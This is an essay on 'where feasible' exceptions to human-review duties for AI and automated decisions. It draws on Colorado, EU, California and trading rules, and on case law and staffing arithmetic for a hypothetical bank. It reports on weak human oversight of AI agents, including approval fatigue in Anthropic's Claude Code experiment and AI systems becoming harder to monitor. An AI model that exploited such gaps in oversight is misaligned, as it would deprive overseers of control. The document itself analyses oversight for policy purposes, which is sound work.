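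Business groups want narrower rules. The attorney general's office issued a revised draft on 6 October, and Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, objected that its section on human review was still too prescriptive. According to the Chamber, the statute requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision. But the statute's definition also requires the reviewer to consider the evidence, not to default to the system's output, and to have enough information to understand how the system produced that output.

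The Chamber makes a stronger argument against a related rule. The law covers only systems that "materially influence" a decision. Under the revised draft, officials would presume such influence whenever the decision-maker saw the system's output and made a decision that agreed with it. Crenshaw replied that a careful employee may reach the same conclusion independently, so the presumption "penalizes accuracy" and weakens the incentive to involve people. But without the presumption, a company could escape the law by having an employee approve whatever the system recommends. The draft lets a company rebut the presumption with evidence of independent review, which seems a fair compromise if keeping the records is not too burdensome.

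Consumer groups, including the privacy organisation EPIC, argued for stronger rules at the public hearing on 26 October. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology companies, banks and others complained of conflicts with existing laws and too little time to prepare.

### Who would enforce Colorado's law

Only the attorney general can enforce the human review right, so a refused applicant cannot sue under this law. Penalties can reach $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Until 2030, if the attorney general thinks a violation can be corrected, he must first give the company 60 days to correct it, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. A company that wrongly refused a review could therefore often avoid a penalty by providing the review after the attorney general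 objected.

For the 2026–27 financial year, the Colorado General Assembly gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the act, assuming it would need less than half of one additional employee. With so little added staff time, the department is unlikely to examine many claims that human review is commercially unreasonable. Companies must keep records for three years but do not have to report how often they refuse reviews. The attorney general must report each year on enforcement actions and correction periods, starting in 2028, but this requirement expires in January 2030, so the legislature may receive only two reports.

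Enforcement might not start on time, either. In the x.AI case, a federal court ordered the attorney general not to act on violations of the 2024 law or its replacement until 14 days after it rules on a request for an injunction, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Violations that occur during that period would apparently not be penalized even after the ruling. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was still suspended in early October. The attorney general has also said he will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. The Chamber complained that this promise is not binding and is too vague to rely on. People who are refused a review have the opposite complaint, that the promise is too lenient, because a company's mistaken but honest claim of commercial unreasonableness would be neither egregious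 nor intentional.

### European rules with no feasibility exception

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision with significant effects that is based "solely" on automated processing. A company may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract or if the person explicitly consents. It must then at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. The article does not limit human intervention to what is feasible or affordable. A company may also automate a decision if a law authorises it, in which case that law sets the safeguards.

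Feasibility does affect whether automating a decision is "necessary". The EU guidelines on automated decisions accept that the quantity of data can make routine human involvement "impractical or impossible". They give the example of an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one job, which may need software to make a shortlist. This allows the employer to automate only the first decision, and a rejected applicant can still ask for a person to reconsider it.

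In November 2025 the Commission proposed relaxing the test so that a company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. Companies would no longer have to argue about volume, but the right to human intervention would remain.

Courts have mostly had to decide whether a person was involved enough in a decision that Article 22 did not apply. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), a German credit agency argued that it only calculated scores and that banks made the decisions. The EU's Court of Justice held that the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The score could still count as one even if a bank employee signed the loan refusal.

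The same year, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered Uber's dismissal of drivers for suspected fraud. Uber said employees had reviewed the cases, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal court found the human involvement little more than symbolic. These rulings help against sham reviews, but they do not establish how much review is enough. Verfassungsblog points out that the GDPR leaves unclear whether human intervention is meant to correct decisions or merely make someone accountable for them.

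The EU also requires human involvement from companies that make enormous numbers of decisions. Under the Digital Services Act, online platforms must handle users' complaints about content removal under the supervision of "appropriately qualified staff", and not solely by automated means. Small companies are generally exempt, but the rest have no feasibility exception. Legislators made the duty manageable by letting platforms automate the first decision and requiring people only at the complaint stage. The phrase "under the supervision of" also gives platforms some flexibility, since it need not mean that someone reads every complaint. Verfassungsblog questions whether a later review can undo the harm of a wrongful removal.

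### California, South Korea and US federal agencies

Zweifel-Keegan notes that California's regulations on automated decisions take effect on the same day as Colorado's new law. They apply when a business uses software to replace, or substantially replace, a person's judgement in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. The business must generally let people opt out, but it can instead let them appeal to a human reviewer who understands the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision.

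A business cannot excuse a poor appeal by claiming that a better one is technically infeasible or commercially unreasonable. If it finds human appeals too expensive, it can generally offer the opt-out instead, but it will need another way to decide the cases of people who opt out, which may also take staff. The opt-out is a more demanding substitute for human appeals than the automated appeal in Colorado's 2024 act. Some hiring and work-allocation systems qualify for separate exceptions, so the choice between an appeal and an opt-out does not protect everyone.

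A business can also avoid these requirements by involving a person in the original decision. California sets nearly the same conditions for that person as for the appeal reviewer, so adding someone to click "approve" should not exempt the business. As in the Uber case, someone would have to find out what the person actually did.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. It requires companies that supply "high-impact" AI, such as systems used in medicine or lending, to arrange for people to manage and supervise it. They must also plan how to explain the system's results and the main criteria behind them, but only as far as technically possible. This qualifier is easier to defend for explanation than for supervision, because researchers still can't fully explain the output of large neural networks, while a company can always appoint a supervisor. But supervision depends partly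 on explanation. A supervisor who can't learn why a system refused a loan may be able to stop the system but not to judge whether the refusal was right. The duties already apply, but the government has said it will hold back fines for at least a year, which postpones the pressure to comply.

In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memo M-25-21, which contains the US government's instructions to its own agencies. Agencies must ensure human oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases", and must add a fail-safe to limit serious harm "when practicable". People affected by AI-enabled decisions should have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate". "When appropriate" is looser than either of Colorado's qualifiers, because it doesn't indicate whether cost, speed or something else makes a review inappropriate.

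The memo is stricter about openly waiving a safeguard. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a minimum practice for a particular system, but only after finding in writing that the practice would increase overall risk or create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. The officer must track waivers and report them to the budget office, and the agency must publish a summary. An agency can avoid this procedure by deciding that a review is not "appropriate". Agencies may therefore use the flexible wording to skip safeguards without the disclosure that a waiver requires.

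## What speed and volume do to human review

When a company says human review is infeasible, it could mean that its system makes more decisions than people can read, that the system finishes acting before anyone can respond, or that nobody can tell whether the output is right. A regulator needs to know which, because each problem rules out a different form of oversight.

| Limit | What it rules out | What people may still be able to do |
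|---|---|---|
| Volume | Reading every decision | Read a sample, or only the decisions that could do the most harm |
| Delay | Approving each action while the system runs at full speed | Set limits beforehand, stop the system, repair the results |
| Comprehension | Judging whether a particular output is right | Check it against other evidence, or keep the system away from such decisions |

A lender facing thousands of appeals could handle the volume by hiring more people, because the appeals can wait for review. Extra staff would do little for a firm whose software buys shares in a fraction of a second, or for a hospital whose software finds patterns in a scan that doctors can't see.

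### Counting the reviewers

Volume is the easiest limit to check, because the number of people a company needs follows from a simple formula:

reviewers = decisions per day × share reviewed × minutes per review ÷ review minutes per person per day

A hypothetical bank has an AI system that clears or blocks 1,000,000 payments a day. A review takes 3 minutes, and each reviewer spends 360 minutes a day reviewing. The bank would need 1,000,000 × 3 ÷ 360 reviewers, or about 8,334, to review every decision.

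| What people review | Payments per day | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Every payment | 1,000,000 | 8,334 |
| A random 1% | 10,000 | 84 |
| Only the 0.5% that the system blocks | 5,000 | 42 |

The bank could truthfully say that it cannot review every payment, but it can still review some. Its choice of which payments to review also determines which mistakes its staff can find. The 42 people who read blocked payments can release money that the system wrongly held, but they never see the fraudulent payments that it cleared.

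A random sample includes mistakes of both kinds but leaves most of them uncorrected. If the system clears 2,000 fraudulent payments a day, a 1% sample would contain about 20 of them. The bank could soon estimate how often its system fails, but the other 1,980 or so fraudulent payments would go through unread. The bank would need 125 people to read both the sample and the blocked payments.

A company can also change the answer by changing its estimate of how long a review takes. At 30 seconds each, 1,389 people could look at every payment, but they could do little more than glance. At 10 minutes each, the bank would need 27,778 people. A regulator should therefore ask for timings from real reviews. The formula also covers only the people at work on a given day. If payments arrive all week and each reviewer works five days, the bank needs 59 reviewers on its payroll to have 42 at work each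 day, before allowing for holidays.

### How often reviewers catch mistakes

The formula gives the number of reviewers but not how many mistakes they will notice. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 documents that required or recommended human oversight, including 23 laws and bills. Green concluded that the vast majority of research showed people could not reliably provide the oversight these policies called for. Green defined "human oversight" as a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm makes a particular prediction, so the criticism applies more to human review than to monitoring a system or setting its limits.

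Some of Green's examples show people trusting a machine too much. Police in London judged live facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Other examples show people overruling a machine and making the outcome worse. American judges often overrode software recommendations to release defendants before trial, which raised detention rates. Judges also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

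The judges' record suggests that a reviewer who often disagrees with an algorithm may just be adding mistakes. This complicates a common test for sham review, found in British and EU guidance, which warns that a decision may really be automated if the reviewer agrees with the algorithm too often. To tell whether a reviewer's changes are improvements, a regulator would have to compare them with what later proved right, which is possible for a fraudulent payment but much harder for a job application.

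Green also argued that requiring human oversight can do harm, because it makes a faulty algorithm look safe to adopt and shifts the blame for its errors to junior staff. Green wanted agencies to produce evidence that a proposed form of oversight works, and to submit it for public approval, before they adopt an algorithm. This seems sensible, though Green's evidence mostly concerned government risk scores and came from before the spread of chatbots and AI agents. Some of the evidence was also positive, as staff who used a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of its errors.

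Newer experiments have found the same tendency to over-rely on machines and suggest some reasons for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as AI-generated. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort, and people who liked AI also corrected fewer. *Bias in the Loop* (2025), which appears to describe the same experiment, found that attitudes to AI predicted success better than demographic factors.

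The finding about effort matters for the design of review software. If a reviewer can approve a decision with one click but has to fill in a form to overturn it, the company has made agreement the easier choice, perhaps without meaning to. It could reduce the pressure to agree by asking for a written reason in both cases.

### How often people approve what AI agents do

The AI company Anthropic has published detailed figures on how users approve the actions of Claude Code, its agent that writes and runs software. By default, Claude Code used to ask the user's permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

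According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. That figure by itself is weak evidence of carelessness, since most of the commands are probably safe and a careful user would approve them too. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, a request showed the tester a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for.

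Only 143 of the testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command. Testers refused about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% after answering 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic ran this test on its own product and used the results to justify replacing most requests for permission with the automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had less to lose than people working on their own files, which may have made them less careful. These weaknesses might explain part of the gap between 13.6% and 89%, but probably not most of it. Low stakes alone also don't easily explain the decline over a session, because the stakes were just as low at the start.

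Catching errors is a separate matter from staffing, and a simple calculation shows how much it can count:

mistakes corrected = mistakes made × share reviewed × share that reviewers catch

If the bank hired all 8,334 reviewers and they caught errors at the testers' rate, they would stop 272 of the 2,000 fraudulent payments. Each reviewer would have read 50 payments two and a half hours into a six-hour day. Fraud reviewers might well do much better than the testers, because looking for fraud is their whole job, while a permission request interrupts a programmer during other work. The bank could measure how many frauds they catch by adding known frauds to the queue.

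Claude Code users reject 39% of plans for whole tasks, but only 3% of requests to carry out a single step. Many rejections may have nothing to do with safety, since a user may just want the work done differently. But users evidently do read plans, and one plan can cover dozens of commands. They may therefore review a few large decisions better than many small ones, provided that the agent keeps to its plan.

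Experienced users seem to move in this direction on their own. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, in which experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often, especially when something looked unusual. In Baum and Laux's terms, they had replaced a gate with a switch. Counting interruptions can't show how many harmful actions these users missed.

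Good evidence from ordinary work is still scarce. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that most writing on the subject is either theoretical or based on controlled studies of rather artificial tasks. Error rates from one experiment are therefore a poor guide to what a particular company's reviewers will catch, and a regulator has better reason to ask the company to measure this than to assume an answer.

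### When the action ends before anyone can respond

Automated share trading is a useful precedent for the limit of delay because regulators have had to write rules for systems too fast for people to keep up with. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker involved in about a tenth of US share trading, lost control of the software that sent its orders to the market. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), from the US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes what happened.

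A technician had missed one of the eight servers when installing new software on Knight's order system. The old program on that server no longer kept track of how many shares it had already traded, so it kept sending orders after filling the customers' requests. The system turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second, and Knight lost over $460 million.

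Nobody could have approved those trades one at a time, but 45 minutes is long enough to shut a system down. Between about 8:01 and the opening of the market at 9:30, an internal system had also sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

When trading began, senior staff at Knight saw a large holding of shares building up in an account that was supposed to have a $2 million limit. Knight had not connected the limit to the software that sent orders, so it had no effect. The program the staff were watching "relied entirely on human monitoring" and did not display the limits, so a viewer had to know them already. It also lagged when trading was heavy.

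Knight had no instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians tried to repair this one while it was still trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers then began running the old program too. The trading was too fast for people to approve, but poor preparation was a large part of why the error became a disaster.

Knight was already subject to a rule meant to prevent this. The SEC adopted it in November 2010, and most of it applied from July 2011. It requires brokers to have controls "reasonably designed" to block certain orders before they reach the market, including orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, have an abnormal price or size, or seem to be duplicates. According to *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (Federal Register, 2010), these controls must generally be under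 the broker's direct and exclusive control. The SEC also requires that surveillance staff receive reports immediately after each trade.

The words "reasonably designed" give a broker some freedom over how its controls work, but they do not seem to let it argue that its trading is too fast to control. In the first case the SEC (2013) brought under the rule, Knight agreed to pay $12 million, much less than the failure had already cost it.

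### What people still control in automated trading

The EU's rules are more specific about what people have to do. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) and the same regulation's text as the European Commission adopted it in 2016, firms that use trading algorithms must work roughly as follows:

- A person chosen by senior management authorises each new algorithm that places orders, and each substantial update.
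- Before release, the firm sets limits on the price, value and number of orders, on the size of its positions, and on how many products and markets the algorithm trades.
- Software automatically blocks orders that are too large or outside the price limits.
- After a set number of repeated executions, the system turns itself off until a designated employee turns it back on.
- The trader in charge and an independent risk team both watch the trading as it happens.
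- The firm must be able to cancel all its outstanding orders immediately, which the regulation calls "kill functionality".

People therefore decide what the algorithm may do and whether it keeps running, but they do not approve each order. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes people as "on the loop" when they watch and intervene, and "over the loop" when they set objectives and review overall results.

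People still review individual orders when the firm wants to send one that its own controls have blocked. The risk team must verify the order and a designated person must authorise it. The firm may override a block only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. As at the bank that reviews only its blocked payments, people examine only what the software has stopped.

The regulation also shows that a fixed limit is one way to deal with a vague feasibility phrase. Its preamble calls for alerts "as instantaneously as technically possible", which by itself would invite each firm to argue about its own equipment. The binding text requires an alert within five seconds. A parallel regulation for stock exchanges and other trading venues, published on EUR-Lex, links the two explicitly, calling for alerts as close to instantaneous as technically possible "and therefore within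 no more than five seconds".

The preamble is more flexible about what people do after an alert. They should act as soon as possible, with regard to "a reasonable level of efficiency and expenditure". The difference makes sense because engineers can measure how quickly software raises an alarm, while the right human response depends on what has gone wrong. But a firm could use this flexibility to justify having fewer staff on grounds of cost. The regulation limits that argument by separately requiring "a sufficient number of staff" with the necessary skills.

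Rules this detailed still need enforcement. In February 2026, the EU's financial markets regulator published guidance for national authorities because they had been supervising trading firms differently, including on pre-trade controls and the testing of algorithms (ESMA, 2026). The guidance also touches on the growing use of AI in trading.

Trading is an easier case than many uses of AI because an order has a price and a size, so a firm can set a numerical limit on the harm it will tolerate. A company could cap how many job applicants its software rejects in an hour, but the software could still reject the wrong people within that cap. Stopping a system also doesn't undo what it has already done. Kill functionality cancels orders that are still waiting, but the firm keeps the shares it has already bought.

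### When a reviewer cannot judge the output

Comprehension is the hardest limit to overcome by adding staff or time. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin gives the example of a hospital that buys software to find tumours that doctors cannot see. The software may rely on tiny correlations between pixels. A doctor asked to confirm the result by looking at the same scan would need the ability that the hospital bought the software to provide.

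Htin applies a well-known American formula for negligence, under which someone is at fault for omitting a precaution if:

burden of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the loss

Htin argues that the doctor's burden of verification "effectively approaches infinity" in such a case, so the doctor could escape liability for not verifying. That goes too far as a general rule, because a doctor who cannot see the pattern can often order a different scan or take a tissue sample with ordinary effort. Verification becomes infeasible only if there is no other evidence to check or the patient cannot wait for it. Htin proposes putting more of the duty on the developer, who would have to show that people can actually oversee the tool.

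Companies often respond to this problem by having the system explain its answers. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reviews some studies in which explanations increased people's over-reliance on AI and others in which they reduced it. Explanations helped when checking the AI's answer was easy compared with doing the task alone. If the bank's system reports that a payment is going to an account opened yesterday, a reviewer can look up the date. A report that the payment "resembles earlier fraud" gives the reviewer nothing to check and may only make the decision seem better justified.

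More involvement might also help people understand what they are judging. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) compare three ways to plan a car journey with software. The driver can accept or ignore a single proposed route, choose from several, or answer questions while the software works out a plan. They think the third approach has the greatest potential for safety, because a person who is involved repeatedly can notice a problem before the system reaches its final output, though the process is also less predictable. It also takes the most time, so a company that makes many decisions could use it for very few of them.

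Human review of the most advanced systems may be becoming more limited. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

### Better review and cheap delays

Reviewers can do better than these results suggest if companies organise the work differently. One method, which *Trusting the Tool* notes reduces over-reliance, is to have people reach their own decision before they see the AI's. Htin suggests using it in court, where a judge would record reasons before seeing a defendant's risk score and would have to reconcile the two if they differed.

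People don't much like working this way. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) cites research in which such measures reduced over-reliance, but people rated them lower than software that demanded less effort. The measures also take longer. If deciding first lengthened the bank's reviews from 3 minutes to 5, it would need 70 people for the blocked payments instead of 42. That increase is significant, but it is less than 1% of the staff needed to review every payment.

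AI can also help with volume by choosing what people read. Suppose a second system picked out the 2,000 most doubtful payments among those that the first had cleared. Another 17 reviewers could read them all, and would probably find far more fraud than in a random sample of the same size. But people tend to miss problems that a machine has not flagged, so the bank should keep some random checks as well.

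The automated check in Anthropic's experiment did much better than the testers, which is a good argument for using such checks but a weaker one for removing people altogether. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to the live systems a business depends on. A law that requires human review may also limit how much help reviewers can get from software, as Colorado's draft rules would.

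Slowing a system down sometimes has very little downside, particularly before it starts running. The SEC found that a "simple double-check" of Knight's new software could have revealed the missed server and prevented the episode. A review by a second technician would have slightly delayed the installation without slowing any trades, but Knight had no written procedure requiring one.

A company can also slow down only the actions that matter most. Each day, the hypothetical bank could hold its 1,000 largest payments to new recipients until somebody had read them. If reviewers spent 10 minutes on each, 28 people could do the work. Some customers would wait for an unusual payment, but the other 999,000 payments would go through as fast as before.

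## Applying the legal tests to an AI system too fast for its reviewers

Suppose a law requires the hypothetical bank to have a person review its AI system's decisions "where feasible". The system clears or blocks a million payments a day, and the bank would need 8,334 reviewers to read them all. If each reviewer costs $60,000 a year, reviewing every payment would cost about $500 million a year, while reviewing only the 5,000 payments the system blocks each day would cost about $2.5 million a year.

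No court appears to have applied a feasibility exception to human review of an AI system. The results below are therefore inferred from cases and rules on other subjects and are not settled law.

### The system as built and the system redesigned

The bank escapes most of the duty if feasibility is measured against the system it already has. That system releases cleared payments before anyone could open them and cannot pause, so nobody can review one in time to stop it. The bank would still have trouble explaining why nobody reads the blocked payments. Those can wait, so the only obstacle is a shortage of reviewers, which is not a limit of the system.

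If the baseline is a system the bank could build, that system could hold each payment until a person releases it. The hold would give reviewers more time but wouldn't reduce the number of payments. The 42 people who read blocked payments can handle 5,040 a day, so a queue of all payments would grow by nearly 995,000 a day. The engineering test from the Overton Park case, which ignores cost, would require the bank to hire thousands of people or cut its volume to about 0.5% of the present level.

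A workplace safety case suggests that a bank that can't review every payment must still review those it can, a question neither baseline settles. In OSHRC's *Secretary of Labor v. A.J. McNulty & Company, Inc* (2000), a company building a car park from concrete slabs had let an employee walk along the top of a 12-foot wall without protection. The company argued that a ladder was impractical because the floor beside the wall was unfinished. The floor ran along about two-thirds of the wall, and OSHRC held that the company should have used a ladder there, because an employer "must comply to the extent that it can". A court might demand less of the bank if the law required review only "if feasible", which reads more like a yes-or-no test.

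### What the cost tests require

The British test of gross disproportion excuses a safeguard only if its cost exceeds the benefit several times over. To apply it to the bank, assume that the system clears 2,000 fraudulent payments on each of 250 working days, and that the average fraud is $1,000. The frauds then total $500 million a year. Nobody has set a multiplier for fraud, so this example borrows the 3 that HSE's nuclear inspectors use for risks to workers. The bank must review everything unless:

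$500 million > 3 × $500 million × share of frauds that reviewers catch

The bank therefore has to review everything if its reviewers would catch at least a third of the frauds. If they caught only 13.6%, the rate at which testers refused dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, three times the benefit would be $204 million and the bank would be excused. This gives the bank an incentive to overload its reviewers, because its excuse gets stronger as they catch fewer frauds. A regulator should use the catch rate that a well-run team could achieve.

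Reviewing a blocked payment costs about $2. If one in ten blocked payments was blocked wrongly and reviewers release half of those, the bank spends about $40 for each wrongly blocked payment it releases. That cost is hard to call grossly disproportionate when the payment is someone's rent.

The test treats other kinds of partial review very differently:

- A random 1% sample costs about $5 million a year. At the 13.6% rate, it would stop about $680,000 of fraud, so the test would excuse it.
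- Reading the 2,000 most doubtful cleared payments a day costs about $1 million a year. If 400 of them were fraudulent, reviewers would stop about $13.6 million of fraud even at the same poor rate. The bank would have to do this under an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits.

The result for the random sample seems wrong because the formula gives no value to learning how often the system fails. Justice Stevens made a similar objection in *Entergy* about the fish to which the EPA had assigned no monetary value.

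*Donovan*'s reading of "feasible" is much stricter for the bank, because cost would matter only if it threatened the banking industry. Full review would require a staff about 12% the size of the 2017 workforce of U.S. Bank, a large American bank. Large banks might survive that expense by charging customers more. But *Donovan* concerned workers' health, and a court might not read a law about payments the same way.

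"Commercially reasonable" is the easiest test to apply, because a court has applied it to a bank whose software flagged suspicious payments that nobody reviewed. In May 2009, thieves made a series of transfers totaling $588,851 from the account of Patco, a construction company in Maine. Patco's own payments had never scored above 214 on the bank's risk scale, while three of the thieves' payments scored 563, 720 and 785. In *Patco Constr. Co., Inc. v. People's United Bank* (2012), the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, found that the bank "had the capacity" to monitor such payments or warn the customer but had done neither, and that its security was not commercially reasonable.

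The bank lost even though its authentication technology fully complied with federal guidelines, according to Day Pitney's *Court Rules Bank's Security Procedures Were Not Commercially Reasonable* (2012). The law the court applied requires procedures that are reasonable for the particular bank and customer, judged partly by what similar banks do, but not the best procedures available. The court also stressed that it was judging the bank's failures together rather than singly.

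The hypothetical bank could therefore probably satisfy this test by reading its blocked and high-risk payments. But *Patco* was about who bears the loss from a theft, not whether a bank must oversee its software. A bank that had never built the capacity to review payments might also argue that its situation differs from the one in *Patco*, although the practice of similar banks would count against it.

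| Reading of "where feasible" | What the bank must review | Must it slow down? |
|---|---|---|
| Present system and present staff | Almost nothing | No |
| Present system with more staff | Blocked payments, and others after they have gone | No |
| Any system engineers could build, whatever the cost | Everything | Yes, unless it hires thousands of people |
| Whatever the industry can afford | Everything, unless the cost threatens the industry | Probably |
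| Gross disproportion | Blocked and doubtful payments, or everything if reviewers are good enough | Only for payments it holds |
| "Commercially reasonable" | High-risk payments | Only for payments it holds |

### If the bank decides for itself

The bank would prefer the first row of the table, and a real case shows how it might get that result. From at least 2009 until 2014, U.S. Bank capped the number of alerts that its monitoring software could send to investigators. For much of that time it had 25 to 30 investigators, and it kept the caps so it could hire fewer people.

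FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), from the US Treasury's financial crime agency, reports that the caps hid suspicious activity. Bank staff had been testing samples of transactions just below the cut-off, and about half of those they examined over the year to November 2011 led to a report of suspicious activity. The bank stopped the tests in April 2012 and kept the caps. Its main regulator had warned it several times not to fit its monitoring to the size of its staff, and the bank took steps to avoid disclosing the caps.

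Federal agencies imposed $613 million in penalties, according to Paul, Weiss' *U.S. Bancorp Enters into Deferred Prosecution Agreement and Related Resolutions* (2018). FinCEN also fined the bank's former chief operational risk officer $450,000.

These penalties also covered other failures, and they came from agencies and a settlement rather than a court ruling on feasibility. But American bank regulators evidently don't accept a small staff as a reason to leave suspicious payments unread. If U.S. Bank had had a feasibility exception to rely on, it might have recorded the same caps as the limit of what was feasible, which would have made them seem much more acceptable.

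A regulator that decided in advance could have asked for the test results before approving any cap. A court would probably have seen only one customer's loss. Patco discovered the thefts six days after they began, when notices about returned payments arrived by post at an owner's home. A politician might exempt every bank at once to keep payments moving, without examining any bank's system.

### Would exceptions hollow out oversight?

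The broader worry is that feasibility exceptions will empty human oversight duties even if nobody lies. The argument goes like this:

1. Companies choose how fast their systems run.
2. At that speed, people cannot review the decisions.
3. The exception excuses whatever people cannot do.
4. Companies that keep slower systems lose business, so more of them choose speed.

Companies usually choose how fast their AI systems work, but not always. EU law, for example, requires instant euro transfers to arrive within ten seconds. It would be unfair to treat a bank that obeys this rule as if it were avoiding human review. Decisions about loans, jobs and homes are different, because an applicant rarely needs an answer within a second.

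Speed makes review infeasible only if reviewers must approve every payment at full speed. One of the best replies to the infeasibility argument is that the bank can still oversee the system as a whole. That reply works less well when review is meant to give somebody a remedy, because a weekly study of errors doesn't release a wage payment that the system wrongly blocked. But people usually seek remedies after the decision and in much smaller numbers, which makes it more feasible to review their cases individually.

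Whether infeasibility excuses the main duty depends on the rule's wording. It was an excuse under Colorado's 2024 clause, but probably is not under the EU's Article 14. A regulator can also require a substitute measure, as FERC does for the power grid. But a company that decides for itself whether the exception applies, and reports to nobody, can in practice excuse itself regardless of how a court would have ruled.

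The effect of competition depends on who bears the loss from mistakes. Under the law in *Patco*, a bank ordinarily bears the loss from an unauthorised payment unless its security was commercially reasonable, so it has its own reasons to review risky payments. An employer whose software rejects a good applicant may never notice, and the applicant bears most of the loss. The missed reports at U.S. Bank also harmed the public more than the bank, at least until the bank was penalised. Exceptions are therefore most likely to undermine oversight where the people harmed cannot easily make the company pay.

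Exceptions that limit the whole duty and that companies apply in private pose a real danger, but the argument is much less convincing about feasibility wording in general. There is also little direct evidence that companies choose speed to escape review, rather than choosing it for profit and then finding review inconvenient.

### When a company creates its own obstacle

Courts have sometimes refused to let a party rely on a difficulty it created. The clearest statement of this principle comes from a dispute about evidence. A child was severely burned when a pair of pyjamas caught fire, and the family asked the retailer, Sears, for records of similar complaints. Sears said it had no practical way to find them because it filed claims by the claimant's name and not by product.

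The court rejected this in its 1976 *Court's Ruling on Defendant's Motion to Remove Default Judgment*, saying that a company cannot create "an inadequate filing system" and then claim that searching it is too great a burden. The judge also noted that Sears had apparently never asked the manufacturer for the records. The U.S. District Court for the District of Nebraska (2006) followed the ruling. A bank that says its software cannot pause might likewise have to show that it asked the supplier for a version that can.

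The order in which a company does its work can also create an obstacle. At the car park, one crew was installing guardrails while another was still lowering concrete slabs nearby. The builder argued that workers near moving slabs could not wear safety belts because they might need to run. OSHRC answered that the guardrail crew should have waited until the slabs were in place and then worn belts. In effect, the builder had to accept a slower schedule to make the safeguard possible. The bank's equivalent would be to hold a risky payment until somebody was free to read it.

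Some rules expressly deal with self-created obstacles. American factories that treat their waste water before sending it to a public sewage works may not normally divert it around their own treatment equipment. eCFR's *§ 403.17 Bypass* allows a harmful diversion only if it was unavoidable to prevent death, injury or severe property damage, and there were "no feasible alternatives". One alternative is to store the untreated waste, much like holding payments. A factory cannot claim that it had no alternative during routine maintenance if it should reasonably have installed back-up equipment. Losses from delayed production do not count as property damage.

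British surveillance law contains an even closer model. Telecoms companies must help carry out interception warrants, but only by taking steps that are "reasonably practicable". The government can order a company to build the necessary capability beforehand. If the company ignores that order, *Investigatory Powers Act 2016, Section 43* (2016), as it stood in 2021, requires practicability to be assessed as though the company had obeyed. This drafting would work equally well for a pause button, though many people dislike what the law makes companies build.

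The bank might still win. Sears already had a duty to hand over records, while the bank may have bought its system for good reasons before any duty of review existed. Clear wording can also override the general principle. If a law depends only on what a system can "currently" do, as Ofcom's takedown measure does, a judge has little room to consider why the company built it that way.

### The case for keeping exceptions

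An exception sometimes prevents a safeguard from doing harm. In the same car park case, OSHRC dismissed one charge about safety belts because witnesses explained that a worker tied to a line might not escape a falling slab. A union official with 31 years' experience could recall about three people being crushed on such jobs but none falling. Under an absolute rule, the workers would have had to wear the belts anyway.

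A bank can also weaken its security by treating every payment alike. Patco's bank had lowered the threshold for asking security questions from $100,000 to $1, so customers had to answer them for practically every payment. According to the First Circuit, this gave thieves more chances to capture the answers and left the risk scores with almost no effect. If the hypothetical bank's staff had to read a million payments a day, they might give the dangerous ones no more attention than the rest.

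Absolute duties may also produce reviewers who are there to take the blame. Htin argues that a regulator who requires a task people can't reliably perform is "effectively mandating a breach of duty". One of Htin's examples is a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Uber settled with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been streaming a television programme, with negligent homicide. An exception might spare people such a job, but it would not have made the street safer unless Uber had to take some other safety measure instead.

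Companies may ignore a duty they consider impossible, as most American lead smelters did for years, or persuade legislators to repeal it. DLA Piper (2026) places Colorado's repeal of its AI act within a national trend towards narrower AI laws. The repeal is weak evidence for exceptions, because the act already had one for human review. The act's wide coverage and paperwork seem to have caused more of the opposition.

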